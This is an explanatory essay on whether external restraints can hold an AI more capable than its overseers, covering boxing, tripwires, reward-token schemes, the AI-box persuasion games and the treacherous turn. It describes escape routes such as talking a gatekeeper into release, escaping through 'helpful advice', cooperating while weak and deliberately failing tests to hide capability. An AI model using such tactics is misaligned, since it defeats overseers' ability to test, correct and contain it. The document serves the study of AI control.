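# The capability gap between an AI system and its overseers, and whether external restraints can hold

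## What the claim about the capability gap says

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. One of its oldest disputes is about where safety should come from when a system becomes more capable than the people in charge of it.

Either an AI system's goals or external restraints could keep people safe. With the right goals, an AI that could easily disable its own off-switch would leave it alone because it wants people to stay in charge. Restraints limit what the AI can do, since its goals may be wrong. For instance, an engineer might run it on a computer with no network connection and let it send only short written answers to a single operator.

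An external restraint is anything outside an AI's own goals that limits what it can do. Examples include isolation, narrow communication channels, monitoring, restricted permissions and a switch that cuts the power. The overseer is whoever monitors and limits the AI, which may be one person, an institution, or people assisted by other AI systems.

For a long time, most writers on the subject held that safety from a superintelligent AI (one far beyond people at nearly all mental work) must come from its goals, because restraints will fail. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, describes "boxing" as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited contact with a human. Bloom and Multicore do not expect the box to hold in the long term, since a superintelligence could probably persuade the human to open it.

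If only the right goals can make a superintelligence safe, and nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, then building one soon would lead to disaster. Since about 2016, critics have called this conclusion premature. They argue that the first systems able to do really important work may fall well short of superintelligence, and that restraints might hold those systems long enough to get their help with the harder problem of making a superintelligence safe. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky takes the risk seriously but rejects the step from "we haven't figured out how to align an AI" to "we're doomed".

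### A claim that both sides can accept

People in both camps tend to agree that restraints hold when the capability gap is small and fail when it is vast. The capability gap is how far an AI exceeds its overseers in the abilities that matter for escaping or evading them. A program that beats every human at chess does not create a gap in this sense, because skill at chess does not help it escape or evade its overseers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes both points in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. He thinks restraints are most promising for systems short of superintelligence and extremely hard to make robust against superintelligence itself.

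People who accept the claim agree on less than it seems, since they may expect restraints to fail within weeks of an AI passing the best human experts or to hold for decades after that. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, quotes an argument that the writer Vernor Vinge made in 1993. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He may be right about a gap of a million to one, but the example doesn't show what happens at two to one, or at fifty to one when the masters have fast and loyal assistants.

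The claim is informative, then, only if it specifies how large a gap is too large. No single answer can cover every case, because the breaking point depends on the restraints and the overseers. An AI that may only answer yes or no to questions in mathematics has far fewer ways to act than one that has an email account and permission to run code. A lone operator at the end of a shift will miss things that a well-staffed institution with automated monitors would catch. Two people can disagree about whether "restraints work" while one is picturing the lone operator and the other the institution.

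### The useful level, the breaking level and the window

Some notation makes the disagreement easier to state precisely. For now, we treat AI capability as a single quantity, so that every system has a place on one line.

Let U be the useful level, the capability at which an AI can greatly help with safety or other decisive work, for example by researching how to give later systems good goals or by finding and fixing weaknesses in the world's software. Let B be the breaking level, the capability at which a given set of restraints stops holding. B is the overseers' capability plus the largest gap their restraints can withstand, so better overseers and better restraints both raise it.

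If U is below B, the range between them is the window, in which an AI is strong enough to help but too weak to escape its restraints. If B is below U, there is no window, because every AI that the restraints can hold is too weak to be of much use.

A window also has a length in time. If capability rises at a steady rate r, the window stays open for

(B − U) / r

If U is 100 and B is 130 on an invented scale, and AI progresses by 10 points a year, developers have three years between the first AI that can help them and the first that can escape them. If progress is twice as fast, they have eighteen months. At the original rate, raising B by 10 points adds a year, and so does lowering U by 10 points, for example by finding ways to get more help out of weaker systems.

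The formula treats B as fixed, but overseers can use the help they get to raise it. If B rises at a rate b while AI rises at r, the distance between them shrinks at only r − b, and the window lasts (B − U) / (r − b) from the day AI reaches U. If b is 5 points a year, the three years in the example become six. If b is 10 or more, the window never closes. The formula also assumes that r is steady. But AI may speed up AI research, in which case r would rise while the window is open, and the window would close sooner than the starting rate suggests.

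Nobody can yet read U or B off an instrument. The value of the notation is that it separates disputes which people often run together:

- Is U below B? Restraints have a price in usefulness. Cutting an AI off from the internet makes it easier to hold and also makes it worse at most jobs, so a measure that raises B can raise U as well.
- What raises B, and by how much? Overseers can add monitors, recruit other AI systems and secure their computers. It is an empirical matter how well any of this works as the AI pulls ahead.
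- How fast does capability grow? This is the question of takeoff speed, the time AI needs to go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman ability. A wide window is little comfort if AI crosses it in a fortnight.
- Is capability one number? Carlsmith, who also draws it as a single line, concedes in a footnote that it has a great many dimensions. A real system might become dangerous at breaking into computers before it becomes useful at safety research, or the reverse, and then there is no single point at which it "passes" its overseers.
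- Is B finite? The second half of the claim assumes that any restraint gives way to enough intelligence. Some restraints might leave nothing for extra intelligence to exploit, in which case that half is false for them.

### Early forms of the idea

Most of the ideas behind the claim are older than its notation. In 1951, Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he did not ask how anyone would recognise those moments. He added that even if people could do this, the species ought to feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

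That became the central problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His argument requires that machines only be faster than people, not cleverer. People may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. Wiener compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react to the danger.

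On this account, controlling a machine requires both the power to stop it and the information that it is time to do so. Wiener illustrated the need for information with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles still work but the brain no longer receives information about their position, so the patient cannot stand. An overseer with a working off-switch but no timely information is in much the same state. If an automated bottle factory is told only to maximise output, its owner could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

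Wiener's best evidence was an IBM program that learned to play checkers. It used the record of past games to adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That conclusion goes too far, because the programmer could still have switched the machine off. The example shows only that a machine can find good strategies its designer did not foresee, so knowing its design is not enough to predict its behavior.

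Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). But the bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by carrying out the owner's instruction. A programmer may fail to anticipate the intentions derived from their own.

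Wiener concluded from this that if people use a machine with whose operation they "cannot efficiently interfere", they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. Later writers on AI goals adopted this conclusion. Good goals become indispensable when interference fails, which according to Wiener happens when the machine acts faster than its overseers can respond. This is effectively a breaking level, though Wiener did not use the term. To keep the machine from reaching it, Wiener indicated, human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance. In the notation above, B has to rise as fast as capability does.

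Wiener also described the tension between usefulness and control, using the example of slavery. He argued that a master wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, and that the two do not go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their less intelligent Roman owners. This is the worry that B lies below U, but the analogy cannot show that it does, because human slaves had desires of their own from the start.

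In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how the gap could keep widening. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic form of this argument.

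Good went on to write that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would be asking the machine how to control it before they knew how themselves, so something else would have to keep it honest while it answered. That could be its goals or restraints that still held for the moment, and "docile" covers both. Anyone who now hopes to use a restrained AI to solve the problem of controlling stronger ones relies on a version of Good's condition, and that plan can work only if U comes before B.

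Good also guessed that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". Good offered no data for this figure. If it were right, the gap between human level and far beyond it would be small, and a developer with twice the budget could close it before the overseers had learned much from the weaker machine.

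Good's views on goals and off-switches are clearer in two other papers, which Muehlhauser excerpts. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good responded to the suggestion that people should simply stand ready to cut the power, writing that a machine whose advice people follow could come to influence who stands at the switch. Good added that people therefore need to watch the machines' "motivation", "if possible, just as we should with politicians".

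Later writers hold four positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his followers hold that restraints fail once a system becomes smarter than its overseers, which puts B too low for restrained systems to be of much help. Nick Bostrom and Chalmers regard restraints as a stopgap, worth having on the way to superintelligence but no substitute for good goals once it arrives. Others, including Carlsmith in *AI for AI safety*, think U may be far enough below B for restrained systems to give decisive help, if developers use the time well. The most optimistic position is that overseers who use capable AI never face a fatal gap, because B rises with the capability of the systems they oversee.

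## The view that restraints fail once a system outthinks its keepers

Overseers can only block the escapes they think of. An AI that thinks faster or better than they do may find one they missed, and it needs to succeed only once. The overseers also want something from the AI, so they can't seal it off completely, and a clever talker can mislead them. These points make up most of the case that restraints fail once an AI is close to human ability. Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky made that case between 1993 and 2008, mainly with imagined examples. In those examples, the gap between the AI and its overseers ranges from none to about sixty billion to one.

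### Vinge's fast prisoner

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called confinement of a superhuman AI "intrinsically impractical" and gave the example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters. He was replying to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler expected superhuman AI and thought it dangerous, but he argued that people could hold it with rules or physical barriers, examine its results and use them safely.

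At that ratio, one hour for the masters is a million hours, or about 114 years, for the prisoner. Vinge allowed the prisoner some years to find a way out. Five years for the prisoner is a little over two and a half minutes for the masters, who would barely have time to notice that anything was wrong.

The difference in speed also hinders the prisoner, because the masters still read and type at their own pace. A person can read perhaps 600 words in two and a half minutes, so the prisoner has five years to compose about a page, and then waits almost two years for every minute the masters spend thinking it over. The prisoner has an enormous amount of time to plan but learns about the masters only as fast as they reply. Escape through "helpful advice" suits these conditions, since a page may be enough and the masters want good advice. Masters who ignored all advice would be safe from this kind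 of escape but would have no reason to keep the prisoner.

The prisoner in Vinge's example has an ordinary human mind and differs from its keepers only in how fast it thinks. Vinge called an AI with only this advantage weakly superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind, would matter far more, and asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to a single human insight.

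The prisoner example assumes that the prisoner could find a way out given enough time. A dog behind a combination lock would still be there after its thousand years, but the assumption is plausible when a human mind is trying to mislead other human minds. Vinge's argument is therefore strong for an AI that thinks about as well as people and vastly faster. It is much weaker when the speed advantage is small. At ten times the guards' speed, an eight-hour shift gives the prisoner two working weeks, and a few more guards might make up for that.

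Vinge had a separate objection to building rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would then favor the dangerous machines. This objection would hold even if the rules worked perfectly. He also thought Good, who had hoped for a "docile" ultraintelligent machine, had missed the most disturbing consequence of his own idea. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

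### Yudkowsky's case for relying on goals

Vinge hoped that people might do better by using computers to extend their own intelligence, while Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI with good goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design document for the non-profit Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky explained why he would not rely on restraints. He wrote that methods that depend on the AI being dim or misinformed might work very well in the short term but would "fail utterly in the long term". He also argued that designers should assume nobody can constrain an AI by force.

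He called that assumption "conservative" in the engineering sense. The designer of a toll bridge should plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, and the designer of an AI should likewise plan for one that nobody can hold. Read this way, the assumption is a safety margin. It provides little evidence about whether restraints would fail, since engineers plan for loads that may never come.

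Yudkowsky thought an AI would most likely improve itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours. If he was right, a restraint that could hold only a slightly superhuman AI would work for a few weeks at best. Much of his case against restraints depends on this forecast, because it implies that any small capability gap would become vast before the overseers could react.

Another of his arguments doesn't depend on speed. He thought that people who pile safeguards on safeguards are preparing for events that come long after the real failure: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." An AI that can rewrite its own code can remove whatever it doesn't endorse, so the only features that will last are those it would restore if someone deleted them. This is a good argument against restraints inside the AI's code, but a weaker one against a locked door or a monitor on a separate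 computer that the AI can't reach.

Yudkowsky gave little argument for his claim that physical isolation would probably fail. He wrote that a hostile superhuman AI "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" even if its makers lock it in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal, and that one loose on the internet "definitely" does. He asked readers to accept this for the moment because he considered the consequences of failure a topic for a different theory. He gave no figure for how far beyond human the AI in the basement would have to be.

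Yudkowsky came closest to one with an idea he called the Bayesian Boundary. An AI crosses it when it understands its programmers so well that it can predict everything they might say to it, so their words give it no new information. He introduced the idea to explain how a well-meaning AI would treat instructions. It also describes a gap at which overseers could learn little by questioning a hostile AI, since the AI would know in advance each question and the answer that would satisfy them. Yudkowsky added that anyone who firmly believes such prediction is impossible need not worry about the boundary.

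In the same document, Yudkowsky recommended a restraint for primitive systems: a counter to detect a sudden jump in self-improvement. In his example, a program normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself per day. If it made 50,000 without a programmer's approval, it would have to stop pursuing more, and at 51,000 the counter would save the program's state and shut it down. The counter would have to run at every improvement, because an hourly check might come too late. Yudkowsky conceded that the counter would miss a program that became dangerous through a few very good improvements.

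Yudkowsky thought an earlier program, Eurisko, had needed something of the kind. Written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, it could improve its own rules of thumb, and in Yudkowsky's view it was safe to switch on only because it wasn't capable of runaway self-improvement. Physicists had at least calculated whether the first atomic bomb test could ignite the atmosphere, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk.

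He thought restraints could catch a system while it was still approaching human ability, but would be almost no help once it had passed that level. This position is so pessimistic because he also claimed, in 2022, that no system weak enough to restrain could do anything decisive.

### A narrow human range and a thin channel

If restraints fail at a level of capability near the top of the human range, the width of that range matters. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky described a diagram he often drew in lectures, a line of intelligence that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to the village idiot, with Einstein right beside the idiot, and then continues far past them both. Everyday experience suggests a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On Yudkowsky's picture, an AI could go from below the dullest person to above the brightest in a short step,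 and overseers would have little time with a system only slightly beyond them.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky replied in the essay that the distance between two people is tiny "in the space of brain designs", since both have the same brain parts. That is true, but similar designs can perform very differently, and only one of the two men could have come up with general relativity. An overseer needs to know how much better the AI is at deceiving people or breaking into computers, which the diagram doesn't measure. Yudkowsky took his examples of minds at the far right from science fiction. He admitted this was generalizing from fictional evidence, though he thought such fiction helps people imagine minds unlike their own.

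*Creating Friendly AI* contains a better argument for the same view. Yudkowsky asked when anyone had last taken a job away from one person and given it to ten chimpanzees. He was arguing that one large AI might outdo many small ones, but the point also applies to oversight. If a superintelligence is as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees, adding more overseers may not help much. However, human overseers have a large advantage that chimpanzees lack, because they build the AI, choose its training and can read what it writes.

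Just before the essay on the diagram, Yudkowsky published a short story that puts human beings in the AI's place. He explained in *My Childhood Role Model* that readers who picture an AI looking through a webcam tend to imagine a helpless ghost, and don't apply even their own creativity to its problem. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and humanity lives in a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens. The aliens make contact by making stars flicker at one bit per second. Their first message is half a megabyte long and takes about seven weeks.

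From this and a few later pictures, people work out much of the aliens' physics. They learn the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, talk their way into network access and trick an alien into helping them build machines in the aliens' world. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. If an alien day is like one of ours, the ratio is about sixty billion to one, or sixty thousand times the gap in Vinge's example. The escape is convincing because the story gives the prisoners every advantage at once. Besides being faster, they are cleverer than their keepers, and they keep a secret for half a billion years without the keepers ever suspecting anything.

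One argument in the story holds even if the gap is smaller. Each bit of evidence can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits can pick out one possibility in a million. A capable mind may therefore learn far more through a narrow data link than its keepers expect. If so, Vinge's prisoner could learn a lot about the masters from a few short replies.

Yudkowsky noted two limits to this. A bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and a reasoner would need infinite computing power to learn everything it possibly could from its evidence. The second limit leaves open how close a real system could come to that ideal. The keepers can make use of the first. If they send in only what the task requires, and it carries no information about them or their computers, the system cannot learn about either from it, however intelligent it is.

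### The AI-box games

Some years before the story, Yudkowsky had tried a demonstration he called the AI-box experiment. He described on a web page how the argument behind it usually went. Someone would suggest keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky would answer that a superhuman AI would talk the programmers into releasing it, and the other person would insist that no words could change their mind. So he offered to play the AI himself in a private text chat of at least two hours, and to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, if he failed to get out.

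The page lists two games Yudkowsky played in 2002, one against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and one against David McFadzean in July for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. By his later account, he then played three more against people who had offered thousands of dollars, after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first and lost the next two, for three wins in five games, and then stopped playing. Bloom and Multicore also count five games by Yudkowsky, and another 26 by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers rather than waiting for volunteers and set no time limit. They report that both players got out in many of their games but not all.

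The first two games had few rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a full set afterwards. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. For the AI player to win, the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, nor does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper may be as stubborn or irrational as they like, and may drop out of character, so long as they keep talking.

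Other rules favor the AI player. A single gatekeeper decides whether to open the box and may not consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests the AI's cure for cancer or inspects its source code, the AI player decides the result. Until the minimum time is up, the gatekeeper also can't arrange for the AI to be destroyed as soon as it argues for its freedom.

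Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that a skeptic who read a transcript would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that", and would learn nothing about the arguments that might work on them. That worry is reasonable, but secrecy also hides why the gatekeepers gave in. One commenter on a later replay pointed out that a gatekeeper might agree to lose because a reported escape would make people take AI risk more seriously. A real AI could not use that appeal, since it works only in a game. The commenter suggested letting a trusted third party read the logs and say whether anything like that had happened.

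Other people have replayed the game since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the AI and one as a gatekeeper who wanted to talk the AI into staying in the box. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter there said a gatekeeper could easily hold out by giving the same refusal to every offer and putting up with two boring hours.

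The most detailed account by a losing gatekeeper is *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, by Datawitch, a software engineer who played against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch described the two as roughly equal in ability and had been certain of winning. The game lasted about four hours, and Datawitch was exhausted by the time they let the AI out. No money was at stake, and they had told only a few friends about the game beforehand. Ra also had the advantage of knowing Datawitch well, though a real AI with access to years of someone's messages might have the same advantage.

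### What a human win can show

Some people prompted these games by claiming that nobody could talk them into opening the box, and a person of ordinary ability then did. Restraint can therefore fail without a capability gap when a single keeper has to keep talking to the AI and can release it without anyone else's approval. A superhuman AI would presumably do at least as well as a human player, and it would have longer than the one evening a player had.

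It is harder to say how often such a keeper would fail. Yudkowsky himself called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. For his first games he wanted people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded, while the three later players were mostly curious. That difference or the higher stakes might explain why he started to lose.

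Reports of the replays are probably skewed as well, because a surprising escape makes a better story than a gatekeeper saying no for two hours. One commenter on Datawitch's post had won easily as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had done so without reporting it. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 against $10,000 that they could hold out against any human player.

The stakes in a game are also much lower than the real ones. Datawitch knew that releasing Ra would not endanger anybody, whereas a real keeper might be risking everyone's life, which should make them more careful. But a real AI might be able to deliver the cure for cancer that a player can only pretend to have, so the temptation would also be greater.

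The games provide very little evidence about restraints that don't depend on a single keeper who talks with the AI. If five keepers all had to agree to release the AI, and each independently had a 60 per cent chance of giving in, they would release it about 8 per cent of the time. Real keepers would not be fully independent, since an argument that works on one may work on the others. But they could also compare notes and report each other, which the games' rules forbid. Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants others might try and said he did not have the time himself.

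Overseers could also withhold the power to release the AI from everyone who talks to it. Persuading the operator would then achieve much less. The AI could still escape through helpful advice, since this doesn't require anyone to decide to release it. To guard against this, the overseers would have to check the advice before acting on it, and how well they can do so depends on how far the AI's understanding exceeds their own. The box game doesn't test this, because its rules exclude such escapes and both players are human.

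Prisons are a useful comparison because inmates are about as clever as their guards and badly want to get out. One commenter on Datawitch's post argued that prisoners and staff play the box game all the time and that the prisoners almost always lose. Another replied by citing two escapes from the same Pennsylvania jail. Walls, shifts and divided authority let an institution hold most people of equal ability for years, even if individual guards are easy to fool, but some still escape.

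This case relied almost entirely on thought experiments. Vinge imagined the prisoner, and Yudkowsky stipulated the disaster in the basement, drew the scale of minds and invented the aliens. The observations consist of a few dozen conversations between people, and the players reported the results themselves. The players were roughly equal in capability, while the imagined examples begin at a gap of a million to one. When Yudkowsky published his story in 2008, nobody had yet seen a restraint tested against a machine slightly better than its keepers at getting out.

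## The view that restraints are a stopgap on the way to superintelligence

Between 2010 and 2014, several writers agreed with Yudkowsky that no restraint would hold a superintelligence, but they still wanted developers to use restraints. They reasoned that the first AI to match people would probably not be a superintelligence, and that a barrier that held it for even a few years would give its makers time to study it. None of these writers quantified how capable an AI would have to be to break out. Chalmers came closest by defining the levels of capability he discussed.

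### Chalmers's leakproof world

Chalmers sorted future systems into three grades. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He proposed that developers build the early systems inside a simulated world and watch how they behave before giving them access to the real one. In the ideal version, which he called a leakproof singularity, nothing inside the simulation can get out.

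He then argued that this ideal is "impossible, or at least pointless". Observing a virtual world lets information out of it, and that information can influence the observers, who have the power to release the AI. An AI+ that could talk to them might describe all the diseases it would cure if released. An AI++ could work out enough human psychology to know what would persuade them. Even without a conversation, an AI++ that had read human texts could model its observers and act in whatever way would get them to release it. Developers would therefore have to keep information about people out of the virtual world, and even then its design would reveal something about its designers.

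Chalmers wrote of an AI++ that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will", but he thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period of safe observation for AI and AI+. This puts the level at which restraints fail somewhere in the enormous range between the best human mind and a mind as far beyond it as it is beyond a mouse's. His evidence was the reasoning above and a footnote to Yudkowsky's AI-box games. He conservatively assumed that AI would take decades to cross that range, but thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. The period of safe observation could be shorter than either estimate, since the restraints might fail early in the range.

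Some later readers missed the distinction between perfect and imperfect seals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a passage that uses Chalmers's phrase to illustrate a "general consensus" that nobody can keep an AI confined. But Chalmers was describing a perfect seal, and he went on to recommend imperfect ones for early systems.

He also described a restraint that would slow an AI's progress. Developers could run the AI's mind separately from the simulated world, so an AI that examined its simulated body would find no brain to improve. This lowers r, the rate of progress, which lengthens the window. Developers who disliked what they saw could slow the simulation down. Chalmers hesitated to recommend switching it off, because if the AIs inside were conscious, that would be a form of genocide.

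In another footnote, he suggested that the time for developers to decide might come when the systems start to design systems as intelligent as themselves. This sign is more useful than the comparison with a mouse because overseers could hope to see it happen. Developers have not followed his advice to keep information about people out, and now train language models on vast amounts of human writing.

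### Oracles, tokens and tripwires

In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined a narrower design, an Oracle AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at human level, and they found considerable challenges even with this limited system. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. This leaves open how capable an oracle would have to be before its restraints failed.

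Two years later, in the book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. He thought developers had to have some method working before the AI became superintelligent, since afterwards it might be strong enough to stop them. Capability control includes boxing, incentives, stunting (making the AI less able than it could be) and tripwires. Bostrom thought these methods were useful mainly while a system was under development, and he advised treating physical confinement as "icing on the cake".

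Bostrom argued against relying on a box partly because people are easy to manipulate and partly because designers miss things. He described a subtle physical leak that a careful engineer might never have thought of. The leak is easy to fix once someone has pointed it out, but he wondered how many similar flaws remained.

If developers stunt an AI too little, it may be clever enough to make itself more intelligent, and if they stunt it too much, it is "just another piece of dumb software". There is a usable middle if U lies below B, but Bostrom did not settle here whether it does. He did argue that withholding information would not be enough to make a superintelligence safe. He suggested that it might infer from a database about peptide chemistry what instruments chemists have and something about the minds that planned the experiments. Keepers who try to provide only the information a task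 requires may therefore reveal more than they realize.

The numbers in one of his incentive schemes imply a level at which it would break. Developers give the AI the goal of collecting secret strings of digits, called reward tokens. The overseers hand these out one at a time and can destroy the rest if the AI rebels. The first token gives the AI 99 per cent of all the value it could ever obtain, the next 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes that its risk of losing the next token is less than 1 per cent if it cooperates and at least 2 per cent if it rebels.

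Counting only the next token, cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, of the remaining value. If a successful rebel gets everything and a failed one gets nothing more, rebellion is worth at most 0.98, so the AI cooperates by a very small margin.

With these numbers, the scheme can fail once the AI thinks its chance of seizing the tokens is above 98 per cent, and a wider capability gap makes it more likely to think so. The scheme can also fail at a smaller gap. Bostrom pointed out that the AI might not trust the overseers to keep rewarding it, and that the overseers have to be able to tell whether its work is really in their interest. The scheme only works if the AI wants the tokens, so it also depends on motivation selection.

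A tripwire is an automatic test that shuts the system down if it finds signs of danger, as Yudkowsky's improvement counter would. Bostrom considered tripwires important during development but doubted that they could hold a full superintelligence, because people could not be sure that it lacked a way around the tripwires. He also warned that impatient managers might switch the system back on, which can happen even without a capability gap.

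Bostrom also argued that restraints would not be a lasting solution even if they never broke. A severely stunted AI is safe, but it does nothing to stop another project from starting an intelligence explosion a little later. Developers who rely on restraints therefore still need a plan for AIs they don't control.

He was vague about when restraints would fail. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him saying that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time". In a public talk the same year, he said that the genie would get out sooner or later. Both remarks are consistent with restraints lasting a few hours or a century, and both are about an AI that is already superintelligent.

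### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument against using experiments to find the capability level at which restraints break. In such experiments, developers would test an AI in a box, make it a little more capable if it behaved well, and test it again. But an AI with bad goals may cooperate while it is weak and then turn on its makers without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

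The argument relies on the fact that good behavior in the box is useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to help people has a reason to earn its release, and so does an AI that wants only to count grains of sand. Suppose developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that their AI has bad goals. If a bad AI would misbehave in one test out of a hundred, 500 clean tests would bring that chance below 0.2 per cent. But if a bad AI would recognize and pass every test, the chance would stay at 20 per cent however many tests it passed.

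Such an AI might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose, so its makers would underestimate its capability. They would then not know the breaking level or how close the AI is to it. An engineer can often learn the strength of a beam by loading it gradually, because it bends and cracks before it collapses. An AI that plans ahead would not challenge its restraints until it expected to overcome them. Its record would be perfect at every level below B, whether B was far off or one upgrade away.

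Bostrom imagined how a whole society could make this mistake. In his scenario, driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents over some decades as they become more intelligent, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. They are right about those machines, but Bostrom wrote that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

An AI can also turn against its overseers without having planned to. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do that is good work. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realize that putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. The AI wasn't pretending before then, so even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception.

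The planned version requires the AI to be good at hiding its intentions by the time it has intentions it would want to hide. An AI only just clever enough to think of deceiving its overseers could be bad at it, and Bostrom himself suggested monitoring an AI's thoughts for the moment when it first forms the intention to conceal something. The AI also has to judge when it can win, which is difficult without practice, and its makers learn a great deal if it tries too early. It may have to hurry if they are about to replace it, though Bostrom answered that an AI might accept being replaced if it expected its successor to have similar goals.

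Overseers can also plant false opportunities to escape and see whether the AI takes them. Bostrom recommended such "honeypots" during development, and they work as long as the AI can't tell them from real opportunities. So early warnings are possible, even though the treacherous turn makes it hard to identify the capability level at which restraints fail before an AI reaches it, and harder still as the gap grows.

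### The perfect harm-checker

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) offered a mathematical proof in place of these judgments about psychology and strategy. The proof relies on a result from the 1930s about the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

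The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker. For any program and any input, it tells in a finite time whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, with an input I, that runs in isolation and so can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
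4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise it does not.
5. The harm-checker's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. Since this would work for every T and I, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

The paper defines containment as running a program if it is harmless and blocking it if it is not. Perfect containment in this sense is impossible because it needs a perfect harm-checker, which cannot exist.

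The proof is correct, but it does not depend on the capability gap. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that a computer can run. A phone with enough memory can do the same and, as they note, Turing thought a disciplined person with paper, a pencil and a rubber could too. If the result set a breaking level, ordinary computers would have passed it in the 1940s. A more intelligent overseer would not help, because no computer program, however intelligent, can be a perfect harm-checker.

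Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and that nothing terrible has happened, but they say it is not obvious that this practical safety would extend to superintelligence. They may well be right, but the reasons for doubt would have to come from what a superintelligence can do, as they do in Chalmers and Bostrom.

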